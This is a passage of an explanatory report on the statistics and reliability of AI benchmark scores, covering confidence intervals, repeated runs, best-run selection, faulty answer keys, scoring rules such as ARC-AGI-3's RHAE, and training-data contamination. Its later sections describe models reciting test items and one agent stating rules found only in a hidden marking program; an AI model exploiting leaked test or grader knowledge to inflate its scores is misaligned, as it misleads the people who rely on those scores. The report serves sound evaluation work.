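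The effect can be even greater when a test has only a few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school maths problems in which each template yields many versions with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much one model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each. The ordinary 95% confidence interval stayed about as wide, so with 10 templates it contained the correct value only 51% of the time.

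Clustering also makes scores on Humanity's First Exam less precise, because 544 prompts in families of four carry less information than 544 unrelated prompts would. The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game share most of their rules, so the number of games is a better guide to a score's precision than the number of levels.

### Comparing two models item by item

Most readers want to know whether one model is better than another. Suppose Model X solves 102 of 120 puzzles (85%) and Model Y solves 96 (80%). Anyone who has only these two scores must combine their standard errors, which gives √(3.3² + 3.7²) = 4.9 points. The 95% interval for the difference is then 5 ± 9.6 points, so Model Y could still be the better one.

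If both models worked on the same puzzles, the testers can estimate the difference more precisely by comparing the results puzzle by puzzle. Suppose both models solved 95 of the puzzles and both failed 17, while Model X alone solved 7 and Model Y alone solved 1. The 112 puzzles on which they had the same result don't favour either model, however hard or easy they were. The standard error falls to 2.3 points when it is calculated from the differences on each puzzle, and the interval becomes 5 points plus or minus 4.5. The percentages are the same as before, but the interval is less than half as wide and no longer includes zero.

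Comparing two models item by item makes the estimated difference between their scores more precise, and the gain is larger the more they tend to get the same items wrong. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this comparison reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Miller calls this a free improvement, since models tend to do badly on the same items. The comparison requires the result for each item, but leaderboards and press releases usually give only the totals.

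Even with this method, detecting small differences takes a large test. Miller calculates that, under fairly favourable assumptions, a benchmark would need about 969 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time. Many leading reasoning benchmarks have a few hundred questions or fewer.

### Why the formula fails on small tests

If a model solves all 30 items on a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but this doesn't mean the model will never make a mistake. If it solves 29, the 95% interval runs from 90% to 103%, even though a score can't exceed 100%.

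In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined how often such problems matter. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which is the source of the 1.96 in the formula and applies reliably only to large samples. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items for models whose true accuracy they had set, and counted how often the interval contained that accuracy. With 100 items, it did so 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and with fewer items it did so less often.

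They recommend two replacements for the simple formula. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, always stays between 0% and 100%. Bayesian intervals start by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely, then update that assumption with the results. For 30 right answers out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 100%, which is much more sensible than the simple formula's 100% with no margin of error. For 24 out of 30, it runs from 63% to 90%, while the simple formula gives 66% to 94%.

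For a score of 102 out of 120, the two methods give intervals whose ends differ by only about a point, so the simple formula is good enough for a single model on ARC-AGI-2. It is less reliable for comparing Models X and Y on the same 120 puzzles, because the comparison depends on only eight of them. If the models were equally good, each of the eight would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would occur about 7% of the time. This is above the 5% researchers usually allow, so the interval that just excluded zero was slightly too narrow.

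### Variation from one run to the next

Running the same items again reduces the error caused by randomness in the model's answers, but not the error caused by the choice of items. It therefore helps more when randomness in the answers accounts for more of the error. In an example by Miller, where the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half. More runs could not reduce it by more than two thirds in this example, because even a hundred runs of a 30-item test cover only 30 items.

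Miller estimates that on a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, doing ten runs instead of one lowers the smallest score difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. This is a good reason to do the 8 to 32 runs that are usual on that benchmark.

Some testers avoid the variation by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word. Miller advises against this because it can change the score itself. For example, if a model's chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and certainty, its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives the answer it was more likely to give. That answer is right on the three quarters of questions where its chance of being right was above one half, so its score rises to 75%.

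In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this variation on three maths tests. They ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The tests were two American maths competitions, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC (40 problems), and MATH500 (500 problems). Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and up to 13 on AMC. The same model's AIME score also differed by up to 8 points between five computing clusters with different hardware.

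Many research groups had used these tests to show that a new training method improved reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests with the same software for every model, settings tuned to each one, and ten random seeds for the small benchmarks. Several of the models were versions of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. The table gives the average scores ± the standard deviation between runs.

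| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Improvement over R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | (starting point) |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | Not significant |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | Not significant |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | Mostly on the 2024 problems |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | Significant across the benchmarks |

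The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but these gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests. Of the models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR clearly kept its advantage. Reinforcement learning produced more reliable gains when it started from plainer base models, though these were usually smaller than the gains from ordinary instruction training.

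Training on worked solutions from stronger models held up best. OpenThinker, a model trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 against 12.3% for the model it started from, and 26.0% against 7.3% on the 2025 problems. The study shows that some methods did improve scores on these tests, but that single runs on 30 problems could not separate them from the methods that didn't.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests of this size. Their results come from small models that solved about a third of the AIME problems, and scores vary less as a model approaches 100%. On 30 items, the standard error is 9.1 points for a model that is right half the time and 2.6 points for one that is right 98% of the time.

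### Publishing the best of several runs

Variation between runs biases the reported score upward if the tester publishes only the highest result. Suppose a model takes a 30-item test five times and gets 23, 25, 22, 26 and 24 answers right. Its average is 24, or 80%. The best run gives 86.7%, and a press release could truthfully say that the model "achieved" this score, although the extra 6.7 points come from selecting the best run rather than from any improvement in the model.

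Reporting only the best run inflates a score, and the inflation grows with the number of runs. If run-to-run scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54. R1-Distill-1.5B had a mean of 28.7% on AIME 2024 and a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so its best run out of ten would score about 36%, almost the same as FastCuRL's average. A developer who compared the best run of a new model with the average of an old one could therefore report a gain of seven points even if the new model were no better.

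This differs from pass@k, in which the tester picks the best attempt separately for each item. In the five runs above, the model might have solved 29 of the 30 items at least once, which would give a pass@5 of 96.7%.

A developer can also select a high score without repeating runs, by testing several settings and publishing the best result. GPT-6 Astra's six Provider Adapter scores on ARC-AGI-3 averaged 98.3%, and OpenAI published the highest, 99.9%. Some of the difference may come from a real advantage of the "high" setting, but with one run per setting, it could also be due to chance.

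## How are answers marked, and what if the marking is wrong?

More runs and more items reduce chance errors, but they don't correct faulty marking, because the same fault affects every run. Testers mark answers in five main ways, and each can go wrong.

### Five ways to mark an answer

With exact match, a program accepts an answer only if it is identical to a stored solution. This can reject a correct answer because of its wording. In the ToMi test, a model reads short stories in which characters move objects around, and has to work out where each character believes an object is. *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of the answers marked wrong on this test were true but too general. For example, a model might name the room when the stored answer was the box in that room.

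In a multiple-choice test, the marking program only has to read which option the model chose, but more than one option may be defensible. SocialIQa, a test of social common sense, describes a situation and offers three answers to a question about it. Some of its questions are so vague that two or more answers are equally plausible, but only one earns the point.

If the model replies in free text, a program has to find the answer in the reply, usually by searching for a pattern. Apple researchers who tested models on puzzles had their program look for a list of moves after "moves =" or in square brackets. A reply that lists the first hundred moves and describes the rest in words would fail, even if the description is correct.

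Testers can also ask a second model to judge the answers, which is useful when a right answer can take many forms, but these judges make mistakes too. When two judge models marked the same answers to more than 4,000 maths problems, the scores and even the ranking of five leading models depended on the judge. Human checkers reviewed a sample of the disagreements and found that the same judge was wrong in 96% of them.

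Partial credit rewards answers that are incomplete or inefficient, which can make uneven performance look consistent. FauxPas-EAI has four questions about each of 44 stories, half of which contain a social blunder. GPT-4 answered 82% of the questions correctly, but it got all four right for only 39% of the stories.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a percentage

ARC-AGI-3 uses an elaborate form of partial credit called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* starts with a score for each completed level:

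level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If people need 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 scores 100%. A model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A model scores zero on any level it doesn't complete. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

A model that beats the human figure can earn at most 115% for a level. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, a model that completes the first four can score no more than (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15 = 66.7%, however efficiently it plays.

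Here is an invented example of one game:

| Level | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution to the game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7 points |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 56.3% | 2/15 | 7.5 points |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3/15 | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 30 | 90 | 11.1% | 4/15 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 5/15 | 0 points |

The model completed 80% of the levels but scored 22% for the game. A model can therefore complete many levels and still get a low RHAE score. It could complete every level of every game and score only 4% under the rule that stops a model at five times the human number of actions.

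The best score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Under the same scoring rule, every completed level earns at least 4% of its weight, so the levels this model completed made up at most an eighth of the total weight.

### The revised baseline and the objections to the formula

ARC Prize changed two parts of the formula in April 2026. The human figure for each level was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best player. It is now the median number of actions among players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of players completed it. ARC Prize also raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%.

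According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the old rule rewarded luck because it compared everyone with the second-best player, and in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. Suppose five people complete a level in 10, 12, 18, 20 and 30 actions. A model that takes 24 would have scored (12/24)² = 25% under the old rule, but scores (18/24)² = 56% under the new one.

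Under the old cap, a player who beat the human figure by a wide margin on every level but one still could not reach 100%, because nothing could make up for the weak level. Extra credit from strong levels can now make up for it. ARC Prize estimates that the two changes together raised scores by about half a point for both people and AI. That is small relative to a person's score but as large as the best model's entire score at launch.

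Critics object that squaring penalizes models too heavily for falling short of human efficiency. It can also change which model ranks first. Suppose Model A matches the human number of actions in half of the games and completes no levels in the others, while Model B completes every level of every game with 1.5 times as many actions as people. Model A scores 50% and Model B 44%. Without squaring, Model B would score 67% and rank first. The foundation uses squaring because, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, a model would otherwise get half credit for taking twice as many actions as people, which would make it harder to tell near-human play from much weaker play.

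Another objection is that the caps hide superhuman performance. A model that needs half as many actions as people gets the same 100% as one that only matches them. This matters more now that leading models score close to 100% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize introduced the level cap because a model that found a shortcut, such as finishing a 20-action level in two, could otherwise have that level dominate its average for the game. The paper's formula applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow 132% for a level, but its text and the documentation both give 115%.

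Critics also point out that the human figure leaves out everyone who failed the level, so 100% doesn't represent the average person who tried it. ARC Prize makes the narrower claim that at least two people completed each game, and that a model scoring 100% has completed every level at least as efficiently as the median player who completed it.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute in 2025 showed how much a marking rule can affect conclusions about reasoning. At Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted to see how reasoning models cope as a problem grows while its rules stay the same. They used four puzzles:

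- **Tower of Hanoi:** The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a temporary place. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
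- **Checker Jumping:** Red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forward.
- **Blocks World:** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The team tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size. A simulator replayed each list of moves, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at around eight disks, which require 255 moves. Near that point the models began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills for planning.

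In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test. Lawsen, who credits most of the reply to Anthropic's model Claude Opus, made two main objections. The first was that some answers were too long to write. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes 82,000 tokens, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000. The second was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because the Apple team had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs. A correct answer that the puzzle was unsolvable would have scored zero.

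The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication by a Spanish team, gives the general rule that the puzzle has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is less than twice the boat's capacity. For a boat that holds three, the limit is five pairs.

The output limit explains much less. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. An early version of Lawsen's reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, claimed that the Hanoi tests "systematically exceed" the limits at the points where models failed. The revised version says only that the tests risk exceeding them, and acknowledges that most models failed well before the limit. Lawsen now argues that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. One model's reply to a Hanoi puzzle said it would stop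 to avoid making the answer too long.

The Apple team also revised its paper, dropping Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but it kept its conclusion. The models mostly failed River Crossing puzzles with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in just 11 moves. On the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 to 50 moves, long before the length of the answer could be a problem.

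Lawsen also asked several models for a short program, in the language Lua, that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of asking for the 32,767 moves. The models did this with "very high accuracy", although Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable figure. Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models solve these puzzles with programs, because standard solutions are probably in the training data. Writing a well-known program is a different skill from carrying out thousands of steps without a mistake, so the programs don't show that the models could carry out the steps.

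### What later tests of the puzzles found

Long answers are hard to get right under a rule that allows no mistakes. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of making each move correctly, however large the puzzle. It would solve the Tower of Hanoi 77% of the time with eight disks, which take at least 255 moves (0.999²⁵⁵), 36% with ten disks and 1.7% with twelve. Its score would fall even though it was just as reliable on every move.

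*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a similar explanation. Models had to write out the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with randomly labelled disks, so they couldn't rely on a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves increased, in line with a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate. The paper attributes the collapse to these errors rather than to a failure of reasoning.

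But a constant error rate does not fit all of Apple's results. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made one mistake in every 50 moves on puzzles of all sizes, it would have completed the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but it solved that puzzle almost every time. Its error rate per move must have risen on larger puzzles, for some reason this calculation doesn't account for.

*Lost in Context* (July 2026) tried to separate failures of ability from failures caused by a model's concern about length, which it calls "context anxiety". It gave six models 270 Hanoi problems that required between 7 and 4,095 moves. Concern about length accounted for 73.4% of the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% of those of DeepSeek-R1, two of the models in Apple's study, but only 10.7% of those of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. This supports Lawsen's revised argument for the older models, but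 it is hard to reconcile with Apple's finding that these models made wrong moves early, since an answer that only stops too soon contains no wrong move.

The Spanish replication also found problems unrelated to length. On the Tower of Hanoi, models often cycled endlessly through legal moves without getting closer to the goal, according to The Decoder. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again found a collapse at higher complexity.

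The later tests therefore confirm that models fail on long versions of these puzzles, but the explanations for the failure differ. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticises the Apple team for overlooking mundane explanations in favour of a grand one. This criticism is fair because a single pass-or-fail mark can't distinguish a model with no plan from one that makes a mistake at move 200 or stops writing too soon.

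### Faulty problems in FrontierMath

In the River Crossing case, the items themselves were faulty. FrontierMath had the same problem on a much larger scale, although more than 60 mathematicians helped write it and other experts reviewed the problems. At the launch, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

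The true error rate was far higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, for a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

Epoch AI has corrected such errors before. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the marking program had rejected correct answers to one of the hardest problems, so Epoch AI gave the point back to GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. Each of the set's 48 problems is worth about 2 percentage points. Epoch AI also corrected a misstated problem and ran the stronger models on it again. In a third case, several models correctly solved a public sample problem as printed, but its author had meant to ask a different one.

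Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors found in the full audit "small but critical". On the corrected problems, models rank in a similar order but all score higher. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest.

The corrections' share of the increase is harder to determine. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by an AI consultancy, reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4 and attributes most of this to the corrected problems. The effect appears smaller when calculated from the scores. A score of 35% on the old set means about 17 of 48 problems. If all 19 of the faulty Tier 4 problems were among those 48, GPT-5.5 had solved 17 of the 29 sound ones, or 59%. It should then score about 59% on the corrected set too, unless the repaired problems were unusually easy. The rest of the increase may come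 from chance or differences in the set-up.

### Faulty questions in tests of social reasoning

Mousavi and colleagues audited SocialIQa, ToMi and FauxPas-EAI by having two researchers review every item. They found flaws in 576 of the 1,954 SocialIQa questions they checked (29.5%). Most of these questions had errors of meaning, such as an action attributed to the wrong person. Others had duplicated or garbled text, or answers that no real person would give. In a batch of 600 ToMi questions, the answer key was wrong for 50.

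The researchers then tested the models again on cleaned versions:

| Test | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, cleaned | o1, original | o1, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQa | 81% | 90% | 80% | 92% |
| ToMi | 70% | 85% | 76% | 86% |
| FauxPas-EAI (single questions) | 82% | 84% | 70% | 71% |

On SocialIQa, the cleaning also reversed the order of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1. GPT-4 scored one point higher than o1 on the original questions but two points lower on the cleaned ones. FauxPas-EAI scores hardly changed, since only 4 of its 44 stories were faulty.

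These gains may be somewhat too large. Mousavi and colleagues used odd or unfairly penalised model answers to help find faults. Reviewers who look hardest at the questions models get wrong will find more of the faults there, and removing those questions raises the scores. The models date from 2020 to 2024, so the results are better evidence about the tests than about current AI.

### The ceiling on an honest score

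Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong for ten of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. To score 96%, a model would have to give the key's wrong answer on at least six of those ten questions.

In the original FrontierMath, 203 of 350 problems were sound. If correct answers earned no credit on any of the others, the highest score a model could get by reasoning correctly would have been 58%. The real maximum was probably higher, because solvers may still have been able to reach the stored answer on some faulty problems. Faulty problems may help explain why Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the models then available could solve less than 70% of the benchmark, even with many attempts.

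The ceiling is much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 of the test's questions to 12 models and looked for questions on which the models agreed with one another but not with the answer key. They found 69, and the key was wrong on 63 of them, so a perfect test-taker would score at most 98.8%. There may be more errors, because this method misses any question where the models give the same wrong answer as the key.

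A score above the ceiling is suspicious because a model has few legitimate ways to give a wrong answer that matches the key. It could guess correctly on a multiple-choice test, but Besiroglu and colleagues put the chance of guessing a FrontierMath answer at less than 1%. It might also make the same mistake as the question's author, or work out what the author meant to ask. If a question is merely ambiguous, a model will sometimes match the key without cheating.

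Testers can separately examine the questions whose answers in the key are wrong. If a model gets nearly everything else right but repeatedly gives the key's wrong answers on these questions, it most likely saw the key, or text copied from it, during training.

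## Had the model already seen the questions?

Researchers call it "contamination" when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions, their answers or close variants. A model that repeats the mistakes in an answer key was probably trained on that key. Memorised correct answers are harder to detect because they look the same as answers the model worked out.

### Four kinds of familiarity

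A model has most clearly seen a question when its training data contains an exact copy. Many benchmarks are on public websites such as GitHub, where developers collect training text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other ways test items get in, including blog posts that discuss the solutions, collections of practice questions, and developers who add the items on purpose to raise a score. Correct answers to these items are not fair evidence of reasoning, even if nobody meant to cheat, because the model may have recalled them.

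Training data can also contain a test problem in other words or another language. If learning to solve the training version is enough to solve the test item, the model has much the same advantage as if it had seen an exact copy. The line between this and ordinary learning is blurred, though, because a good textbook also teaches methods that solve test items.

People disagree about whether it is acceptable to deliberately train a model on a benchmark's public examples. Some benchmarks publish practice items for this purpose, but a model that has trained on them is hard to compare with one that hasn't.

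Whether familiarity with a test's format undermines a score is also disputed. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason through the fourth, but for a model that has seen 10,000, the next one can be routine. People also improve with practice papers, and this isn't usually considered cheating. A high score after such practice still predicts how well the model will do on similar problems, but it is weaker evidence of how well it will do on unfamiliar ones, which is what abstract reasoning tests are supposed to measure.

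### What each check can detect

| Check | What testers do | Main blind spot | Can outsiders run it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-overlap search | Search the training data for passages from the items | Paraphrases and translations | No, because they need the training data |
| Completion test | Show the model part of an item and ask for the rest | Answers that a model learned but does not recite | Yes |
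| Statistical test | Measure how predictable an item's text is to the model | Ordinary text that is predictable anyway | Rarely, because they need word probabilities |
| Marker string | Put a unique code in the benchmark's files and ask the model for it | Copies of the items without the code | Yes |
| Twin test | Write new items of the same kind and difficulty | Unnoticed differences in difficulty | Yes |
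| Perturbation test | Change details that should not affect the skill an item needs | Changes that make the item harder | Yes |
| Private items | Keep the items unpublished | Familiar formats and public source material | Only if the owner of the items allows it |

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) checks several benchmarks for contamination using a statistical test called CoDeC. The test measures how probable each item's text is to the model, with and without other examples from the same benchmark as context. These examples usually make new text easier to predict, but they can disrupt the recall of memorised text. The contamination score is therefore the share of items that become less probable when the examples are added. The test doesn't work on most closed models because they don't provide the necessary probabilities.

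Marker strings, also called canary strings, mainly help developers remove documents that contain them before training. If a model can reproduce a benchmark's string, it was trained on text containing that string, but the text may not have included the test items. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have been trained on copies of the items that left it out.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method works reliably across all kinds of contamination and all levels of access to a model. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato argue in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) that the truthful answer to whether a closed model has seen the questions is often "unknown".

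### What a search of open training data found

Outsiders can search training data only if the developer publishes it, as the makers of the open model Olmo 3 did. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a 1% sample of the much larger first stage. They looked for texts similar to test items in meaning, not just in wording, and had a language model judge whether each candidate posed the same problem.

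They found such duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. They then tried the filters that developers use to remove test items. GPT-3's filter looks for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's looks for shared strings of 50 characters. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The data also contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, although the Olmo team had run its own filter. The team has since corrected this.

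Finding duplicates doesn't show how much they raise a score, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran an experiment with MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. They split its 250 items in half and wrote four variants of each item in one half. They trained two copies of the same model on 10,000 examples each. For one copy, 500 of the examples were the MuSR variants. The table shows how much higher this copy scored after ten passes through the data.

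| Model | Items with variants in training | Items without variants in training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The variants improved results even on the half of the test that they did not cover. The models had learned something about MuSR stories in general, but Olmo did no better on another test with detective stories. Olmo's result on that other test is weak evidence, because it was close to guessing there anyway. Part of Olmo's gain also came from the clean copy getting worse during training, from 57.4% to 51.0% on the items without variants. The models are small, and larger ones may react differently.

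### Models that recite the test

Testers who can't see the training data can check whether a model completes test questions from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, reproduced the remaining 40% word for word in 54.6% of the problems. It also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, despite seeing only part of each one. The figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

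Some problem endings are easy to guess, and a model that is good at maths might guess them more often. Newer problems help to rule this out. On the May 2025 version of the LiveMathBench set, the Qwen model completed none of the 100 problems and answered 2% of them correctly. It completed 6 of the 30 problems from the AIME 2024 competition but none from AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release.

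Several research groups reported that Qwen models improved on MATH500 even when training rewarded their answers at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and found that only correct rewards produced steady gains. They concluded that random rewards had merely helped the models retrieve memorised answers.

Completion tests also work on closed models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about the benchmark's programming tasks for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original bug fixes or details of the task descriptions. In one case, Gemini received only a task's ID number and gave the exact line that the human programmers had changed.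 GPT-5 had the solutions and could have given hints, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints. The company no longer reports scores on SWE-bench Verified.

Another method for closed models is to hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Reasoning about the subject doesn't help much in guessing the exact wording of a wrong option, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen the question. But a model that fails this test, or refuses to recite the option, may still have learned the right answer.

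### How much of a score comes from recited items?

The strongest evidence from late 2026 comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of 20 benchmarks and four open base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then produced other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the answer all matched the original.

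Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. It also recited 80.1% of GSM8K. The study then recalculated each model's average score over the 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong:

| Base model | Share of HumanEval recited | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
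| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.2% | 68.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it is severe because it assumes the model could not have solved any of the leaked items on its own. ERNIE's GSM8K score drops from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only about 20% of the items still counted, so it must have solved roughly 86% of those. On HumanEval, it solved all six problems it had not recited.

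These figures don't show that the remaining items were new to ERNIE either. A model that has read a whole test may recite only part of it, so some of those items were probably in its training data too. The corrected average may be too low, because it gives no credit for recited items that ERNIE could have solved anyway, or too high, because it gives full credit for items that ERNIE remembered but didn't recite.

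The same study looked at finished models that work as agents. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro worked on 63 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark. On nine of them it stated rules that appeared only in the hidden marking program, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. A model can sometimes guess such rules. In one task, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the permitted range of each voice in a four-part harmony, which it could have based on the typical ranges in music textbooks. The increase from one model to the next is stronger evidence of earlier exposure to the benchmark than any single example.

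### Twin tests

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so by 2024 many researchers suspected that models had memorised it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems made to resemble GSM8K. People wrote all of them without help from language models, and independent solvers checked the answers.

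A twin test is useful only if it is as hard as the original, and the team checked this in three ways. First, people shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from the old set and 4.36 from the new one. Third, two models scored about the same on both sets, and neither could have trained on GSM8K because they date from before or around its publication.

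Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral model families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops. But the leading models of the time showed hardly any drop, and even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had seen GSM8K too but could solve its problems anyway. A simple calculation shows why exposure would then have little effect. If a model can solve a share *p* of the items by itself and recalls the answers to a share *c* of all items, whether easy or hard, its score is:

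score = p + c(1 − p)

A model that can solve 60% of the items and recalls half of the answers scores 80%, 20 points too high. A model that can solve 95% and recalls half of the answers scores 97.5%, only 2.5 points too high. Contamination therefore inflates scores most on hard tests, where recall can supply more answers that the model couldn't work out.

### Tests with altered items

Writing a thousand new problems is expensive, so other researchers change the existing ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which the names and numbers could be changed. They generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 tests of 100 problems, and gave the tests to 25 models.

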